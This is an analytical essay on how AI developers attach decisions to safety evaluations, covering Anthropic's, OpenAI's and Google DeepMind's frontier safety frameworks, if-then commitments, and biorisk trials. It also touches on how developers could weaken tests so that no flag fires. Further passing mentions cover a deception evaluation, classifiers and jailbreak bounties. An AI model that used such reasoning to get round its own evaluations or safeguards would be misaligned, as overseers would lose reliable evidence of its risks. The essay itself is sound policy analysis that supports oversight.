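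Zhang and Esposito did not test their central proposition, which they derived from the model. The firm evaluated the whole deployment and never varied the intensity of evaluation, so they had nothing to compare. To see whether findings influenced software changes, they looked at when the changes were made. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% came within a week of a reviewer's sign-off, against 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence of no influence, because the same test detected the link in only 37% of simulations where a finding prompted every change. They recommend that firms record which finding motivated each change at the time they make it. A frontier developer could keep such a record for its safety evaluations with very little effort.

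They have not measured the evaluations' effect, so they calculate how much of the fall in tickets the evaluations would need to have caused to break even. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer interview-related tickets than they would have if the ratio of interview-related to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. At $100 a ticket, the programme pays for itself if it caused 18% of that fall. This leaves out the engineers' time, but it replaces a vague question about the value of testing with one the engineers might be able to answer.

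### Do tests without a gate still pay?

Most people who run evaluations think a test can be useful even if it cannot stop a launch. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), by a group from universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, but that not all of them need to determine whether a model launches. For example, a test of one kind of debugging may reveal a weakness in a coding agent that developers should fix. Whether that weakness should also block the launch depends on how often users would run into it and how serious the consequences would be. Other tests act as guardrails, and a rare but damaging failure on one of these may be enough to stop a release even if average quality has improved.

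This position is sensible, but almost anything can be said to have "a role in decisions". For each supposed benefit, it helps to ask which decision it serves, who makes that decision and by when.

Evaluations used to guide fixes do best on this test. Engineers choose what to repair before the next update, and often need only modest evidence. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) point out in the Microsoft paper *The Illusion of Evaluation* that one verified, serious failure can justify a repair even if nobody knows how common it is. The benefit disappears if no one is free to make the repair.

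Building a baseline is a good reason to run an evaluation when somebody will act on the comparison. A test called Blocker Deception appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and again in the card for GPT-6.2 six weeks later. The October score lets OpenAI see whether the newer models are worse before deciding whether to launch them. If OpenAI would have launched them regardless, neither the October score nor the November one affected that decision. The scorer also has to stay the same for the comparison to be valid. At micro1, the gap between two reviewers was larger than five months of improvement, and Zhang and Esposito warn that when an AI model does the scoring, a new version of it counts as a new reviewer.

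Informing customers is a weaker reason for these evaluations than it seems, even though customers can read a system card before adopting a model. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of a rail operator considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Its managers want to know whether the tool will create extra work for staff and shift liability onto frontline workers. Many organisations can't run their own evaluations, so they rely on available scores that look rigorous but measure other things. The scores are also hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, observe that AI companies often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

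*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' reports were also often too vague to inform government policy. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, Meta disclosed only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do, without making clear whether it had tested the model with or without safeguards. Some regulators and outside assessors can act on evaluation results, but they would need more detail than this.

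Chou and colleagues count an experiment as valuable for researchers' learning if it changes a relevant belief or informs a later action. Netflix, for instance, tests some changes that it will not launch whatever the results, partly to measure what its whole programme of experiments achieves. That information could presumably affect how much the company spends on experiments. A test that changes only beliefs has to be defended as research. It also has a less obvious drawback because, as Chou and colleagues note, each new evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret.

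The best argument for a test that can't affect the current launch is that it can help the developer prepare for a later one. Bowen and colleagues consider a model with no dangerous capabilities. Whether it refuses dangerous requests matters little for its own release, because it couldn't help much anyway. But if it often agrees to them, the developer should strengthen its safeguards before releasing a more capable model. The company decides how much work to put into safeguards, and its deadline is the release of the first model that could do serious harm. A result that would be worth 2.08 at that later launch, but has only a one-in-four chance of still being current by then, is worth 0.52 today.

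A test can have an action attached even if its results are unsurprising for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews system cards at length, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that many things need to be in them "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. The sharper test in the running example passes 872 of every 1,000 models, so an outsider would seldom see it change a decision, but all its value comes from someone acting on the other 128.

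### Stating the decision in the report

Outsiders could judge this more easily if developers wrote down what each test was for. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice to propose a reporting framework that covers evaluations from design to publication. Its "decision linkage" entry should explain which concrete decisions the results will inform and which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as shipping or not shipping, mitigation, redesign or closer monitoring. Evaluators should also identify the intended audience and the uses to avoid. For the Opus 5.5 test on influence operations, the decision linkage entry might state how much worse than Opus 5 the model could do before Anthropic would retrain it.

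So far this is mostly a proposal. Reuel and colleagues have built a platform that combines published records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but they included only the items that evaluators were likely to have published already. The platform's data fields cover a benchmark's goals, audience and limitations, but not planned actions. They allow a link to a preregistration, a public plan made before the evaluation, but none of the 635 benchmarks has one. By design, the platform also sets no pass marks and only shows readers what is missing. That seems right for a library of benchmarks, whose creators can't foresee every decision their tests will inform. A developer testing its own model before launch can't give that reason for leaving out planned actions or pass marks.

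Palia and colleagues make a more demanding proposal for individual products, called a Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record. Each record ties one version of a product, and one claim about it, to one decision. Evaluators identify the proposed action, the alternatives and the claim needed to justify the action before they design the test. If the test uncovers a severe failure, they might fix it, restrict the capability, strengthen the controls or defer the launch. If the test does not measure the relevant risk, they should stop using the score to support the claim. Finally, they record their recommendation and who accepted the remaining uncertainty.

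Palia and colleagues warn that their record could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for filling it in rather than for reasoning well. Decision linkage is open to the same abuse. A developer could complete the entry by writing that the results "will inform our overall risk assessment", without committing anyone to any action. Published if-then commitments are supposed to prevent this by specifying which response follows from which result.

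### A short checklist

Four questions are usually enough to tell whether a planned test has an action attached:

1. Which decision is the test for, who will make it, and when?
2. What would that person do after each plausible result? At least two of the answers have to differ.
3. Will the result reach that person in time, and will somebody be free to carry out the step?
4. Has anyone written these answers down before the test begins?

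Zhang and Esposito give enough detail to link one of micro1's own tests to a decision and a date. Reviewers scored live interviews and also a staging version of Zara, where engineers tried out changes before release. The decision was whether to move those changes into production. The firm's engineers presumably made it, and the next two releases came on 16 and 29 July.

The regression never reached production, but the evaluation scores may not have been the reason. The average overall score in staging fell early enough to act on, from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, weeks before any release. But the engineers reverted one of their changes on 23 June, the week before the scores reached their lowest point, and there is no mention of an evaluation in the log.

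The test does worst on the questions about responses. Zhang and Esposito mention no score at which the firm would have held a release back, so it is unclear whether 6 was a pass. The staging average had recovered only to about 6 when the firm released on 16 July, and it was still between 5 and 6.5 around the release on 29 July. The choice of measure would also have mattered, because the nine detailed scores barely moved while the overall impression collapsed. A rule based on the detailed scores would probably have let the faulty version through. If the firm had decided in May not to release anything with an overall score below 7, both July releases would have had to wait, at least until somebody explained the low scores.

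## Setting the decision rule before the test

A decision rule is a statement, made before the test, of which result leads to which action. "Release nothing that scores below 7" would have given micro1 such a rule, but the firm could still have argued about it in July. People might have disagreed over whether to use the latest batch or an average of several, whether a failing version had to wait a week or until somebody found the fault, and whether the head of engineering could release it anyway. A complete rule settles these matters in seven parts. For the developer in the running example, they might be:

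- Measure: a named team runs the biology test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions.
- Threshold: a score of 60 or more counts as a flag.
- Action: the company adds filters to requests and answers.
- Deadline: the team finishes the test four weeks before launch, and the filters work before any customer gets access.
- Decision-maker: the head of safeguards confirms the flag and orders the filters.
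- Override: only the chief executive can waive the filters, and must give the board written reasons.
- Amendment: the company can change the rule whenever it likes, but a change applies only to models it hasn't tested yet.

If the company leaves a part blank, somebody will fill it in after seeing the result.

The value of a decision rule also depends on whether the developer follows it. Suppose that when the test flags a model, the developer follows the rule with probability q and otherwise ships the model unchanged. The sharper test, which was worth 2.08 per launch when flags always led to safeguards, is then worth 2.08 × q, or 1.04 if the developer follows the rule half the time. If the test costs 1 to run, the developer has to follow the rule at least about 48% of the time for the test to be worth running. Outsiders will find q hard to estimate, because flags are rare and a developer could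 go years without having to act on one.

### What the frameworks settle and leave open

Some companies define the threshold much more precisely than others. Anthropic (2023) put a number on part of it in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A later model would reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without help, defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. It would also reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic gave no number for misuse and was still developing the tests with biosecurity experts.

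OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance but treats the results as a first indication. Its Safety Advisory Group then uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds are written descriptions, and some would be hard to check in time. For example, a model can reach the Critical level in AI self-improvement by letting OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI could confirm this only after those months had passed. The other sign of the Critical level, a superhuman research agent, should appear earlier but is at least as open to dispute.

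Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines its Critical Capability Levels in words. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels so that it is warned before a model reaches them. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the assessors judge that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Moving a threshold that triggers too early could be reasonable, but it allows people to change the threshold because of the result. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and only xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

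The two OpenAI levels differ mainly in when the company has to act. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, two weeks after Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

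OpenAI's requirements for a High model also depend on the subject. In biology, it requires strong security around the model, and safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In AI self-improvement, it requires only the security, so a High finding there would not by itself add a filter to a launch. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that this version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it barely specifies the level of assurance OpenAI needs. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

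Google DeepMind decides less of its response in advance. It recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, but says it may choose specific mitigations only after a model reaches that level, because it can't always foresee what will be appropriate. For models that can fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, it recommends much stronger security, provided the whole industry adopts it.

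Anthropic's original policy had the most detailed sequence of steps. If a test signalled level 3 and the security measures for that level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and analyse the risk. If it found that the test had been too conservative, it would build a new test and continue training. If it found that the model was close to level 3, it would not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

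The original policy was also the most careful about timing. Anthropic measured growth in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without better training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. If a model just missed triggering one round of tests, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still be about 1.5-fold short of the dangerous level while the testers worked.

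All three companies give the decision-maker a lot of discretion. OpenAI's framework sets no special conditions for an override by the chief executive. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" has to find the remaining risk acceptable, but the company doesn't specify who sits on it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the governance section thin and objects that the company relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Anthropic's original policy allowed an override only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also, at various times, reserved the right to relax their rules because of competitors.

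All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updating their frameworks. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a change and leadership decides, so leadership can rewrite the rule as well as override it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. This is a stronger check, but Anthropic promises only to publish a change by the day it takes effect. The company revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

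### Why commit in advance

Committing to a decision rule before the test can help only if companies fall short of ideal reasoning, or if other people react to what they expect a company to do. An ideal reasoner would add the safeguards after a flag on the sharper test anyway, so a rule requiring them would change nothing, and a rule requiring anything else would lead to a worse decision.

One failing is the temptation to explain away a bad result. Of the 128 models in 1,000 that the sharper test flags, 96 are safe, so somebody who argues in launch week that a flag is a false alarm will be right three times out of four. The argument will usually be sensible and well informed, but a company that accepts it every time gains nothing from the test. Safeguards on all the flagged models are still justified because their burden is small compared with the harm from the one in four that is unsafe.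 This is easy to see when writing a general rule and much harder to keep in mind when looking at one apparently harmless model.

A milder temptation is to rerun the test after each flag and ship the model unchanged as soon as one run passes. If the runs were independent, allowing up to three would lower the value of the test from 2.08 to 1.63, and allowing up to ten would lower it to 0.34, because a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each time. Real reruns on the same model would give similar results, so the loss would be smaller. But a developer can also change the prompts, the scoring or the choice of benchmark, which gives it many more chances to get a reassuring result.

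A medical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and researchers who choose the main one after seeing the data can usually find something that improved. The remedy is to register the main outcome and the planned analysis before the trial begins. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the national trial registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary heart care also improved over those years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

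Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it, though. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans researchers had made for them. They judged that 58 had discrepancies needing correction, and the average trial included about five outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared in advance. The journals had endorsed reporting standards meant to prevent this. A published decision rule is similarly useful only if somebody checks whether the company followed it.

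Another reason to commit is that preferences change as the launch approaches. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described how people who know they will later want to abandon the plan they now think best can either bind themselves to it or choose a less ambitious plan that they will actually follow. Suppose the safeguards cost 5 when the developer makes its plans, but feel as though they cost 25 in launch week, with customers waiting. The switching point rises from 5.9% to 29%, so the developer now ships flagged models without the safeguards, and the planned test is worth nothing.

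Whether the developer should commit to a binding rule depends on whether a late change really costs 25. If that figure reflects only the mood of launch week, the rule recovers the full 2.08. If the cost is real, because customers have built their own plans around the launch date, the rule would lose 0.48 per launch, and the developer would do better to test earlier, when changing course costs less.

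Commitment can also help by changing what other people expect. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) made this argument about governments in "Rules Rather than Discretion". In one example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, its best choice is to build dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses. The government makes the best choice at every step and still gets a worse outcome than if it had credibly ruled out the dams.

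Engineers at an AI company can reason like the house builders. If they expect the company to launch the model whatever the test shows, they will work on features instead of filters. If the test then flags a problem, adding filters will mean a long delay, and by then shipping the model without them may be the better choice. If the engineers believe the company will follow its rule, they will build the filters early and avoid the delay.

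Committing in advance gives a company time to prepare safeguards, which is probably the most practical argument for doing it. Anthropic's original policy included a promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Anthropic still counts its policy's effect as a "forcing function" among the policy's successes, meaning that the public promise led it to do difficult work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. This is a company's judgement of its own policy, but Anthropic's managers were in a good position to observe the effect.

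### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

An if-then commitment is a decision rule that a company has published. Holden Karnofsky argued for these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He proposed the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in ...", with development or release delayed if the mitigations weren't ready in time. Such a commitment doesn't require a company to slow down a model that lacks the capability.

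Karnofsky has also argued that people who disagree about the size of the risks can still agree on a condition. In the running example, the evaluators start at 4% and the chief executive starts at 0.5%, and they disagree about what to do after a flag on the sharper test. They could not agree on a rule for that test, however it was worded. With a better test, which still flags 80% of dangerous models but only 6% of safe ones, a flag would raise the chief executive's estimate to 6.3%, just past the switching point. Both could then agree before the test on what to do after a flag, although they would still disagree about how likely a flag is.

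The idea became something like an industry norm with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit. Companies promised frameworks that would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. A year and a half later, METR counted nine frameworks with capability thresholds, which suggests that companies found it easier to promise a framework than to name the level of ability at which they would act.

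In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause, which set off an argument about whether it had ever been committed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning commitments the company couldn't later escape. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. He argued that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, since they could change the policy if they didn't. Karnofsky answered that in his writing he had always expected if-then commitments to work mainly by leading to government policy, and that he had discussed escape clauses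 from the start.

The critic is right about the logic. If a company can amend its rule after a flag, q depends on what the company wants at the time, and outsiders who relied on the rule were estimating that. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a question of trust, including how far Anthropic had broken its promises. A rule that can be amended still has some value, though. A company that needs its board's approval and must explain the change in public will presumably follow its rule more often than one that can ignore it quietly. The amendment clause in the example would help guard against a change of mind after a flag, because amendments can't apply to a model that the company has already tested.

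### The case for keeping discretion

Anthropic's change log is the best available account of what goes wrong when a company fixes its rule in advance. In October 2024 the company stopped using prespecified tests because they might miss new risks or trigger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it had become impractical for the board to approve them first. The three-month testing schedule had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, so Anthropic changed it to six months. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. It also decided that a model at the 50% threshold for self-replication would no longer need level 3 safeguards, and that reaching the threshold would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation.

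These are good reasons. Nobody in 2023 had much experience of such tests, and following a badly chosen threshold to the letter can do harm. The company that added safeguards after every flag of the noisier test was 0.32 worse off per launch than if it had never tested. A good threshold can also be hard to write. Anthropic revised its later version of the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while other factors slowed progress by the same amount. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

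Each of these changes also moved a choice from before the test to after it. Anthropic gives its reasons each time, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company amended a threshold because it had learned something about the risk or because a model was about to reach the threshold.

Medical researchers may revise their analysis plan during a trial, but they are supposed to finish revising it before anyone finds out which patients received the treatment. A developer could similarly improve its tests and thresholds between models, then freeze them when it starts testing a particular model. It would learn from experience without being able to adjust the threshold to suit the result.

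A developer can also commit in one direction only. The rule might forbid shipping a flagged model without safeguards but still allow adding safeguards to a model that passed. If testers notice something alarming that no threshold covers, the rule doesn't stop them from acting on it. Anthropic's current policy works this way in one respect, since the company says it would strongly consider pausing even where it has not promised to. Such a rule still requires unnecessary safeguards on models that the test flags by mistake, but it removes the objection that a fixed threshold might miss a new kind of danger.

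### The incentive not to find a threshold crossed

The most serious drawback of a binding rule is that it gives the developer a reason to avoid the result that triggers it. Suppose the filters aren't ready, so adding them means a long delay and a fixed loss of 30 instead of 5. The filters would still cut the harm from a dangerous model from 100 to 15. If the evaluation flags the model and the chance of danger is then 25%, shipping it unchanged has an expected loss of 25, and delaying has an expected loss of 33.75. The developer would rather ship, but the rule requires a delay.

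Over 1,000 launches, the rule delays 128 models at a cost of 3,840 and prevents 2,720 of harm. The developer therefore loses an average of 1.12 per launch by using the test, and would be better off with no test or with one that never flags anything. It could end up with a test like that without anyone lying. The testers might spend less time drawing out the model's abilities, the advisers might call a borderline result inconclusive, or the company might choose a more demanding definition of the threshold.

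The developer's figures may leave out harm to other people. Suppose a dangerous model does 400 units of harm without safeguards and 60 with them, and the developer counts only a quarter of the harm in either case. The table compares the original rule with a higher threshold, at which the test flags 16 of the 40 dangerous models and 19 of the 960 safe ones.

| Rule after a flag | Value per launch to the developer | Value per launch to everyone |
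|---|---|---|
| No test, or a test that never flags | 0 | 0 |
| Delay, original threshold | −1.12 | 7.04 |
| Delay, higher threshold | 0.31 | 4.39 |

The developer has a sincere reason to prefer the higher threshold, because the original one would make it delay launches for a step it doesn't consider worthwhile. Everyone else does better with the original threshold if the developer sticks to it. But a stricter rule can do less good if the company has reason to evade it. If the developer would respond to the original threshold by testing weakly, the higher one is better for everyone, because 4.39 is more than zero.

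Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund don't report any case in which Anthropic held back a finding. They add that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the exception for competitors, it would have had a similar incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

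Under the new policy, Anthropic can acknowledge that a model is dangerous without having to stop work on it, so it has less to lose by being honest. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its models' abilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but doesn't treat as binding. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first, but came to think that openness about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

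The change improves candour, but the example suggests a drawback. Releasing the developer from the forced delay raises the value of its test only from minus 1.12 to zero. A company that reports a flag accurately and then ships the model unchanged has informed the public but done nothing about that model. Any further value has to come from readers who act on the report. As Williams and Freund point out, a pause would have been a much stronger signal than a published finding that the risk is too high.

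The Risk Reports also rely on Anthropic's account of itself, since the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out too much for readers to assess the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which the company has found hard to define. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed, because doing so can lead to a review it might prefer to avoid. That incentive should be weaker than before, since an outside review is much less burdensome than a pause. Since late April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and at least 200 employees see each report without redactions and can raise concerns.

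Williams and Freund would have liked more commitments that Anthropic could keep whatever other companies do, such as minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. This fits the arithmetic in the example. The developer is willing to follow its rule as long as the step costs less than 21.25 per flagged model, so it has no reason to avoid a test that leads only to steps below that cost. Such steps may not be enough for a very dangerous model, but they can at least ensure that someone with authority looks at the result.

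The other way to make a rule tolerable is to build the safeguards early, which lowers the cost of the step. With the filters ready, the step costs 5 again and the test is worth 2.08 instead of minus 1.12, so a developer that can't escape its rule would pay up to 3.2 per launch to have them ready. A developer with no rule would pay at most 2.08. So would a developer that has a rule but can easily arrange for the test not to flag anything, because if it doesn't prepare, it gets zero rather than a loss. The rule gives a company an extra reason to prepare only if the company can't easily avoid the flag.

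## Results too uncertain to settle the decision

A developer can write a complete rule, build its filters early and intend to follow the rule, and still not know what to do because the test doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. The example rule avoids this problem by tying the action to a score. A model that scores 57 falls short of 60, so it ships without filters, however uncertain the 57 is. Most safety frameworks instead tie the action to an ability and treat scores as evidence about it. If the margin of error on the 57 is ten points either way, the evaluators may have to report that they can't tell whether the model has the ability. If the rule covers only "above" and "below", the company then has to improvise its response.

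### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic ran into this problem with biological weapons. In February 2026, when explaining why it was rewriting its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Because high scores on these tests suggest greater risk, the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low, but it didn't think the scores made a strong case that the risk was high.

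Beating human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, gives evaluators little evidence that a model has reached Anthropic's threshold. The expert baseline is 22%. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 40% and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%. Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be well short of the threshold, and it now reports the score only to show the trend.

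In the running example, suppose the quick tests flag every dangerous model and 90% of safe ones. A flag would raise a developer's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to only 11%. A pass would prove the model safe, but only 9 models in 100 would pass.

Anthropic gives several reasons why it can't easily turn scores into a level of risk. It doesn't know how skilled the likely attackers are. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down. The tests also have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

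### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

By May 2025 Anthropic already had a "cannot rule out" rule for such cases. A model needed AI Safety Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Anthropic described the policy, a model also needed them if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold.

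Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model, left plenty of doubt about the model's biological weapons risk. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control score. Anthropic had set its threshold for this trial at 2.8 times, but the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, giving a range of 2.0 to 3.0 times that includes the threshold. In a separate exercise, biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days. They noted substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

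Opus 4 fell short of that trial's threshold, but Anthropic switched the safeguards on anyway. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need" because Opus 4 had performed clearly better than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic presented the step as a precaution that the policy allowed, although the step looks compulsory under the company's own description of the rule.

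The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with a weapon. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions, and tightened security around the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that store them. However, the classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

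The tests on Opus 4 probably influenced this decision less than the announcement might suggest. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and to improve them with practice. A somewhat lower score for Opus 4 probably wouldn't have changed the decision. The results seem to have mattered more for Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was not near the threshold and kept it under the baseline safeguards, so a score closer to Opus 4's might well have led to stronger ones.

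Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an outside review, found no strong evidence in these tests that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were largely justified, because the tests make the danger plausible. I think that's right about the safeguards, but it doesn't count in favour of the tests.

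### What the default does to the value of a test

At a 10% chance of danger, the example model has an expected loss of 10 if shipped as it is and 6.5 if shipped with safeguards. The developer therefore applies safeguards by default, and the sharper test can help only by showing that they are unnecessary. A pass lowers the chance of danger to 2.4%, below the 5.9% at which the two options have equal expected loss. The test is worth 2.45 per launch if the developer removes the safeguards after a pass, and nothing if they stay on regardless.

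A "cannot rule out" rule can fall on either side of this, depending on how much evidence the developer accepts as ruling the danger out:

| What the developer requires before removing safeguards | Chance of danger when it removes them | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.4% | 2.45 |
| A chance of danger below 1%, with one run of the test | never removes them | 0 |
| A chance of danger below 1%, with two independent runs | 0.5% | 3.3 |

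The demand for 1% isn't necessarily excessive. If a dangerous model would do more than about 244 units of harm instead of 100, the developer would still be above the switching point after a single pass, so keeping the safeguards would be better. But a developer with a "cannot rule out" rule should be able to say what result would rule the danger out and check that its test could produce that result.

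Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if it concluded the model was below the threshold. In February 2026 it was still significantly uncertain about that model, and it had been requiring level 3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. It now saves its expensive human trials for models below the frontier, for which it has yet to settle the level of safeguards needed. The theory recommends this because a trial on the strongest model would cost a lot and leave the same safeguards in place, while a trial on a cheaper, weaker model could determine whether customers have to accept them.

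The default is also easier to defend when safeguards are inexpensive, and Anthropic found that it could run the level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost. But the default leaves the uncertainty unresolved, and Anthropic admits that this gives it only a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act. A trial might have strengthened that case, even though it would not have changed Opus 4's safeguards.

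### A trial that outlasted its models

When quick tests give ambiguous results, the obvious remedy is a slower, more realistic test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet. One had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025.

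The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence and used a virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

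Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on cell culture, 69% compared with 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every intermediate step. In an analysis they added afterwards, which pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

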